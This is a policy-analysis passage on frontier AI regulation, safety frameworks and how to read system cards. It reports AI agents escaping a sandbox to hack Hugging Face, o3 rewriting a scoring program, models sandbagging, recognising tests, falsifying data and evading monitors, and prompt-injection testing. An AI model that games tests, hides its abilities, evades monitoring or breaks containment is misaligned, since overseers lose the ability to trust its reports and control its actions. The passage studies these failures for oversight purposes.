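Sorting by training computation, or "compute", at least categorizes the model itself. A common estimate is that the main phase of training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 1 trillion weights trained on 35 trillion tokens would take about 2.1 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 3.5 × 10^13), above both the European threshold of 10^25 and the states' threshold of 10^26. The formula doesn't account for what the text was about or how good the training method was.

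Two developers could each use that amount of computation to train a model. Suppose one spends all of it on general text, while the other spends four-fifths on general text and the rest on reinforcement learning with programming problems, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers. The second model might well find security flaws in software that the first misses. The difference could grow if its developer also lets it work longer on each question. That extra computation wouldn't count toward the thresholds, which cover only training. Both models are still frontier models under the state laws, and if the two developers are large enough, they owe the same documents.

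A weaker model can also fall into the stricter category. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give an example from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller version outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no research had found models above 10^26 operations to be especially likely to pose catastrophic risks. Supporters of SB 1047, which used the same threshold and which the governor vetoed in September 2024, mostly treated the number as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

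Even how to count training computation is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed training run. It is also unclear whether a smaller model should be covered if its design came from a model above the threshold. Lawmakers can settle such questions one at a time, and California's SB 53 does count later fine-tuning. But a developer near the threshold has an incentive to prefer whichever counting method keeps its model below it, and two states could reach different answers about the same model.

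The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and letting the provider of a model above it argue that the model does not. But officials need evidence of what the model can do to decide either case well, and the threshold was meant to make that evidence unnecessary.

### The defence that categories only allocate duties

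Defenders can reply that these categories are meant to settle who owes which duties, not to serve as measurements, and that the duties then produce the information. Similarly, drivers need a special licence for lorries above a certain weight, and that rule is defensible even though weight is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular driver is. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, accept that the law uses proxies all the time. They also explain that lawmakers can't easily do without one because researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to detect them. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous properties would come too late to help find those properties.

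I think this is right but incomplete, because the lorry driver then takes a test with an examiner. The provider of a hiring tool sets and marks its own test, and keeps most of the results in a file that the public never sees. The duty that comes with the category has produced some real measurements, such as accuracy by group, but no account of how the tool reaches its scores, because no part of the act clearly requires one.

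The defence also works better when a threshold captures a harmless model, which creates some unnecessary paperwork, than when it misses a dangerous one. The developer of a missed model may never be required to look for the danger, and the mistake can go unnoticed. That makes o1-mini a more serious problem for compute thresholds than the many routine models they may eventually cover.

People outside the process may also treat a risk category as a finding about the system. A high-risk system that passes its conformity assessment carries the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. On a hiring tool, the mark means that the provider has declared its own product compliant, but an employer could easily assume that someone independent has checked the tool for bias.

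### Models that stay inside the company

Categories based on use or release work least well for models a company never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the AI Act, its Code of Practice, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill treated such models as of January 2026. It notes that staff often use helpful-only versions, and that a company may let an internal system change its code or launch training runs, which no outside customer could do. Some of the most consequential uses of AI could therefore involve models no outsider has seen.

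The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. But it also treats a system as in service when a company supplies it for its "own use", so Kwon and Casper find the boundary between exempt research and regulated operation unclear. The act's coverage of general-purpose models looks weaker still, because its definition of own use refers, on its face, to AI systems, and its scope covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. A company that continuously uses its model to design the next one could reasonably argue that this is research. Signatories to the Code of Practice must manage risks throughout a model's life, but Kwon and Casper find that the code requires detailed capability assessments only for external release.

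California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use, but their rules depend partly on whether a company uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines. The quarterly risk summaries that large developers send the state need not include the underlying test data. Internal models can also change between summaries. A company might fine-tune one every week on its own code, so the version described in a summary would have been replaced by the time an official read it. Kwon and Casper found no rule in either law on which changes require an update between reports.

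Regulators also lack the usual signs that something is wrong with an internal model. A public chatbot prompts complaints, news stories and independent research, but an internal model prompts none of these unless an employee speaks up. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, training data and even weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its enforcement provisions also apply only once a model leaves the developer's custody.

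### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies. A developer would be covered if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms build models at the frontier. The rules would cover each of those firms as a whole, including its small models, its unreleased models, and risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an insider sabotaging the company's systems. Financial and insurance law already works this way because products in those industries change quickly.

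This would solve several of the problems above. Nobody would have to decide whether a failed training run counts, and o1-mini would be covered because OpenAI made it. The three state laws already take this approach in part, since their fullest duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. But revenue matters only if the developer has a frontier model, which the laws define by compute. Revenue is also a worse test than spending for models kept inside the company. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could build a very capable model and still count as small, unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

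Spending is also a proxy, and it could miss a competitor that spends less. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that basically every other frontier developer, including China's DeepSeek, copied o1's approach after its release, so techniques spread beyond the firms that paid to invent them. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose abandoning rules based on models or uses altogether. They deliberately leave open what a covered company would have to do, so a spending threshold could bring every OpenAI model under supervision without giving the supervisor any information about them.

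## Published safety frameworks as disclosure of processes

A safety framework consists largely of conditional promises, often called if-then commitments. The developer sets a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and states what it will do if a model crosses it, for example add safeguards, tighten security or hold back the release.

OpenAI's framework requires "special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk", as Nolan (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Readers can learn from this which danger OpenAI has in mind and roughly how it plans to respond, but not how good any particular model is at hacking or whether the safeguards exist yet.

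### Whether anyone follows the process, and whether it works

A company may have all the policies its framework describes and still fail to follow them, or follow them and find that they don't work. For example, many developers test risky models in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. An engineer might leave a connection open by mistake. Even if the engineers follow the policy, the model might find a flaw in the sandbox that nobody knew about. The framework would read the same whether the sandbox worked or failed in either of these ways.

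In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI has also said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If that's right, OpenAI was mistaken about how well its monitoring worked, so even a candid description of it would have misled readers.

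Finding out whether staff followed a process requires looking at logs and records and talking to the people involved. To learn whether the process works, someone has to test it, perhaps by hiring experts to try to break out of the sandbox, or by training a dangerous skill into a model and checking whether the developer's usual tests detect it. Frameworks contain neither kind of evidence, though a company could publish it elsewhere.

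A safety framework's omissions are more informative than its contents. If it includes no plan to look for a certain danger, the company may well not be looking for it, and an outsider can notice the omission without access to the company's systems. A framework is therefore better evidence of gaps in a company's precautions than evidence that those precautions work.

### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

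*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed search for such gaps. It scores the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

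Anthropic had the highest total, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that matched the best score any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 80 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0 and 80, each would average 40, but the peer ceiling would be 80. The actual ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying promises competitors have already made.

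| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | Safeguards and when they apply | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | Finding out what could go wrong | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside a fixed list, which typically includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure whether a risk was severe. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

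Discretionary language weakens many of the promises that do appear. Most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, and it's often unclear who would make the final decision. Some promise to develop a safeguard later without specifying it. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

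Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a score of 18 percent does not measure how safe a company is or what share of the precautions it should take are in place. They list as limitations that the commitments may not reflect practice and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A careless company that hires someone who knows what a risk management document should contain could outscore a careful company with a terse framework.

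At least six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, revised their frameworks in 2026, so their published total scores may be based on promises that are no longer in force.

### Changes that the changelog leaves out

When a developer replaces its safety framework, an outsider who wants to know what changed can compare the two documents line by line, which may take days, or rely on the developer's summary. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader who relies on the summary would miss.

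Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. For example, replacing "must" with "may" would count, but fixing a typo wouldn't.

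Each material change then went into one of three groups. It was announced if the company's own account would tell a reader that this commitment, or its type, had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its type but not how it had changed. Otherwise it was silent. Zhu calculated two rates from these groups:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
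- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes to its framework and clearly describes four of them in a blog post. Three others concern outside testing, and the post covers them only with the line "we have updated our approach to outside testing", so a reader knows where to look but not whether the promises got stronger or weaker. The post doesn't mention the last three at all. The strict rate counts both the vaguely mentioned and the unmentioned changes, which gives (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60 percent. The lenient rate counts only the unmentioned ones, which gives 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent.

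The real figures were very close to this. In the eight revisions for which the company had published some account, Zhu found 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64 percent and a lenient rate of 30 percent. These rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to about 71 and 43 percent. The rates also exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, because none of those changes were silent. Including them would lower the rates.

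The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. If a developer weakens three related promises and describes the change in one general sentence, counting them as three commitments produces more silence than counting them as one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

Zhu also found that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. On the strict measure, companies made 70 percent of these changes silently, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

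The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta's 2026 revision, so it does not show that the frameworks are getting weaker overall. If each new commitment counted as a strengthening, just under half of all material changes would be weakenings. A framework that adds many commitments and loosens many others may be better or worse than its predecessor, depending on which commitments they were, and neither percentage measures that.

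Some individual cases are more informative than the totals. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A revision changed this to acceleration from "historical rates", with no number or dates, while DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have roughly checked the old threshold against a measurement, but the new one leaves much more to DeepMind's judgement. OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item changelog did not mention the change.

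Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy had the most changes of any revision in the collection. It loosened the commitments the company had made unilaterally, including its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic was open about this and explained its reasons at length. But Zhu classed 58 of the revision's 86 material changes as silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic's account never identified the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers could easily have concentrated on the announced change to the pause commitment and missed the removal of the list.

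The study's main weakness is its lack of independent coders. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first pass, and every second-coder check also used a Claude model. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but Zhu also wrote the rules and had a hypothesis about the result, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty items, and their agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced, partly announced or silent was below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements with Zhu were about the line between announced and partly announced, which affects the strict rate. The lenient rate also changed when one round of checks moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. "About two-thirds" and "about a third" are therefore probably as precise as the estimates should be, although the basic finding, that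 companies' summaries omit a lot, held with every coder.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

Under SB 53, California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The first public dispute about this came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned OpenAI's commitment on hacking.

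In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this triggered the framework's special safeguards and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that the model lacked this ability. According to Nolan, the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model.

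OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and decided whether the model met the condition. The last step was also open to dispute because OpenAI, by its own account, had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

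It is hard to say who was right about the wording, but the ambiguity clearly helped OpenAI. To win a case, the state would have to show that its reading of the framework was correct or, if OpenAI's reading prevailed, that the model had an ability nobody knows how to measure well. A clearer promise would at least have avoided the dispute over wording.

This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. One hypothetical developer might write "we will not release a model that scores above 60 percent on this test without outside review", while another writes "we may consider outside review as appropriate". An official could prove a breach of the first promise with one document, but the second is almost impossible to break. Under the same law, the developer that made the more useful promise carries more legal risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's requirement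 as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

A developer can also avoid a violation by changing its promise before it acts. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It is unclear whether the state could ever have enforced Anthropic's pause commitment, because the company made it in a policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, whose terms on revision closely follow the wording of SB 53.

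Some rules limit how vague a framework can become. New York's law requires developers to describe their practices in detail, the EU's Code of Practice sets criteria for what a framework must contain, and from 2028 Illinois will require outside audits of compliance. There is no clear sign so far that SB 53 has weakened frameworks. In Zhu's data, 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments before 2026 weakened them, compared with 72 percent since then. That comparison rests on a handful of revisions, so it can't show that the law helped either. The share of silent changes rose slightly over the same period, from 60 to 67 percent.

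### The Hugging Face attack and the suit against OpenAI

SB 53 did not cover the July attack. The state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047.

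On 21 August 2026, OpenAI then called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, defines these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a developer's internal controls.

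The definition is narrow and closely fits the Hugging Face attack. A model that helped someone design a pathogen during testing, for instance, would not be covered. But the proposal would still be a real change, because the legislature would impose the duty to monitor, and a developer couldn't remove it by revising its own framework.

California relied on laws broader than SB 53 when it sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim seeks penalties under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice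 under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state doesn't need to prove one to win on these claims.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The alleged breach is of internal policies, not the published framework. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its testing environments as secure.

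OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to its strengthened safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The choice of law makes some sense after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. To prove deception, the state can use anything OpenAI told the public about its safety practices, including blog posts, and it doesn't have to show what an ambiguous clause in a framework requires. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and take away any profits from practices the court finds unlawful. This route also gives companies an incentive to be vague, though, because a company that publishes less about its safeguards gives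 a prosecutor fewer statements to contradict.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to state lawyers during the investigation that its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests. A framework describes how a company intends to keep control of its models and would not include such a figure. Even the investigation produced little detail about it. The state's lawyers say OpenAI answered their subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports their view that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions.

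### Itemised changes and the case for flexibility

Zhu would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text, so that revisions are no longer silent. Current rules require less. SB 53 requires a justification, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a few general sentences, like the line about outside testing in the example above.

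A redline is the easiest way to show changes, since software can produce one in seconds. Zhu tested one on a small Anthropic revision with five material changes. The redline showed all five, while the company's written summaries alone would have left two undisclosed by the strict measure. But a redline also marks every trivial edit, and this one did not make the direction of two of the five changes clear. Readers would be best served by both a redline and a list of changes.

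Anyone checking a list of changes would also need the old versions. Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so nobody can check the list against the texts. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework file with a changed one under the same address or version number, and in two of them the changes were material. A duty to itemise changes would be fairly easy to evade unless companies also had to keep every version available.

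The main argument against holding developers to precise commitments is that the science is too new to support them. A company that promises to act when a model passes a certain test may discover a year later that the test measures the wrong thing. It would then have to take a pointless precaution, break its promise or rewrite it. Pausing is even harder to commit to, because a company that stops alone may only let less careful competitors take the lead. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty and that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

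This is a good reason to let companies change their commitments, but it doesn't justify leaving readers to work out what changed. A developer that drops a bad test can list and explain the change in two lines. The list would even help a company with good reasons for the change, since outsiders could see that it had replaced a poor test with a better one rather than just removed an obstacle.

The argument from immature science also applies to some parts of a framework much more than others. A company can decide who has the power to stop a release, and put that in writing, without better tests. In Stelling and colleagues' results, the peer ceiling was lowest for analysing and evaluating risk, at 39 percent, as one would expect if nobody yet knows how to do it well. For governance it was 75 percent, yet the median company scored 20 percent. Only four of the twelve frameworks mentioned anything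 like an executive responsible for risk, and only Anthropic's described the job in detail.

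## System cards and test results as disclosure of capabilities

To learn what a particular model can do, people have to read its system card, which contains many numbers that are easy to misread. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released that September, reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons. The questions are meant to be hard for anyone without hands-on laboratory experience. Astra scored 63 percent, which seems well below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent, the score experts achieved.

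But OpenAI also gives a second score of 90 percent, well above the warning level. Astra answered 38 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly. It refused the other 16 or answered them only in part, as its safety training taught it to do with risky requests. The lower score counts those 16 as wrong, and the higher one counts them as right. Astra's real knowledge lies somewhere in between, probably nearer the higher score because it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless those 16 were harder. Testing a helpful-only version would have narrowed the range. OpenAI took the cautious view and treated Astra as having "High" biological capability, partly because it passed the warning level on three of four such tests.

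### What a published score means

A published score shows how one version of a model performed on a particular set of tasks, with particular tools, instructions and safeguards. Changing any of these can change the score a lot.

Before OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it announced that o3 could solve more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, then measured about 10 percent for the public version. OpenAI had probably tested a version that used more computing power. Both scores may well have been accurate, but only the lower one applied to the model customers could use. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) describes the discrepancy as revealing gaps in performance claims.

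Developers also use different settings for different tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and capability tests at the highest. Each choice is sensible, but readers can't assume that the model is as safe at the highest setting as it was in the safety tests. Similarly, the hacking scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* come from a special access tier, not the default product.

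A model can also score well because its training data included the answers, a problem known as contamination. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. These two discoveries are better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, because its training data can't have included solutions for them.

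The results of safeguard tests depend heavily on how many attempts attackers get. OpenAI tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks. In another test, by the AI security company Gray Swan, attackers got 15 attempts at each scenario and had an estimated success rate of 8.5 percent. The two tests used different attacks, but repetition alone could explain part of the gap. If each attack has a 0.21 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is about 3 percent. Real attackers can usually try more than once, so the figure for 15 attempts is probably more useful.

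Some published scores are wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI revised the scores for a set of medical tests because it had misconfigured the tests.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The result shows that the model has the skill, and later failures wouldn't disprove it. It doesn't show that any customer could do the same, because AISI tested a version without the public product's guardrails against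 cyberattacks.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It may lack the skill, or it may have needed more time, better tools or different instructions. AISI says its results show only the models' minimum capabilities.

A model's success on a test can also be misleading if the model cheated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, when asked to solve a programming problem, replaced part of the scoring program so that it always awarded full marks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found cheating in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one set of tasks. Testers can look for cheating in the record of what the model did, but they have no comparable way to find out what it would have done with better tools.

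METR acknowledged this limit when it published its evaluation of o3 in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and that it expected more elicitation to raise the scores. METR added that testing before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* reports that METR also worried that a model might hide its abilities in early tests. OpenAI now gives a similar warning about its own results, describing them as a lower bound on what Astra could do with different prompts, more fine-tuning or longer runs.

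How hard a developer tries to bring out a model's abilities may depend on what the test is for. OpenAI advertises in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new model beats the previous one by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, and it has every reason to maximize that score. On a test of whether the model can help build a weapon, a low score is more convenient because a high one triggers expensive safeguards. This doesn't mean that developers deliberately aim for low scores on these tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework, for hacking. But a low score doesn't show how much effort went into bringing out the model's abilities, so readers need that information as well.

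### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose a system card reports that a model attempted a dangerous task 60 times and never succeeded. If the model performs at its full ability on every attempt and has the same chance *p* of succeeding each time, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 4.9 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model's true success rate is no more than about 5 percent.

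That conclusion fails if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. A model can do this when it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the model would succeed 20 percent of the time if it tried, but it recognises 95 percent of the trials as tests and deliberately fails those. Its expected success rate is then 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 percent. The chance of no success in 60 trials is 0.99^60, or about 55 percent, compared with about 1 in 650,000 if the model always tried.

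A model that can do the task one time in five would, more often than not, get the same result as a model that can't do it at all. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should still see a 35 percent chance that the model is sandbagging after 60 failures.

More generally, if the model deliberately fails a share *s* of tests, the upper bound on its true success rate is 4.9 percent divided by (1 − *s*).

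| Share of tests the model deliberately fails | Highest true success rate consistent with 60 failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 95% | 97% |

The 60 results are identical in every row, so the reader has to find the share elsewhere. Running more trials helps only a little. Testers would need about 300 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the model in the example succeed at least once. This estimate holds only if the model recognises a random subset of the trials. If something in the test environment reveals that it is a test, such as an implausible company name, the model might recognise all 300.

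### Do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness was already clearly evident in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's model showed that it recognised tests about 13 percent of the time, by saying so or by refusing to answer, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. The company didn't think it was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that recognising a test might make the model's ethical principles more salient.

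The rates in the GPT-6 Astra card are higher. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra mentioned being in a test in its written reasoning in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 28 percent. Astra also behaved much better than its predecessor. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because of the model's evaluation awareness and the short testing period.

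OpenAI tried to measure how much evaluation awareness mattered. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions, with simulated tools, and had a monitor flag misbehaviour. Astra got 53 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still got about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Evaluation awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The check is useful and other developers could copy it, but it can't account for awareness that a model never writes down.

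A bad result can also be hard to interpret if the model suspects a test. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked open-source software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they were more explicit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and that it considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only after correctly working this out, it may be less dangerous in the real world than in these tests. Even that would not be very reassuring, because AISI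 notes that other companies' models had attacked real environments after wrongly calling them simulated.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being detected. It told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. Another AI model then read Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11 percent of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's under the same instructions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

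Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result shows that the model can hide sandbagging, but not that it would do so without instructions. It also deliberately failed only about one in five of the questions it could otherwise answer. At that rate, 60 failures would still put the true success rate below about 6 percent, so the worked example's assumption of 95 percent is extreme.

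Astra has also underperformed without being told to. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers described an experiment in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which the blogger thezvi quoted. They gave Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. It met about 10 percent of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and 16 percent on the others. The researchers had first noticed the problem in real safety work, where Astra's reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the underperformance.

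Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said around the model's launch that he was "very worried" about this, according to Transformer. In November he wrote that there was no evidence the underperformance was strategic, and that Astra may be treating such tasks as dubious but avoiding an open refusal. For someone reading a score, the motive matters less than the model's ability to underperform without leaving an obvious sign. OpenAI could measure the effect only because it had a matched set of tasks to compare.

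OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The biological results are puzzling. On OpenAI's tests, the new model did slightly worse at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

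The blogger's best guess is that the model detected it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. That's possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The testers used different tasks. OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, after finding that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals). Extra refusals could lower a score even if the model knew just as much. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

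### How much companies reveal about their tests

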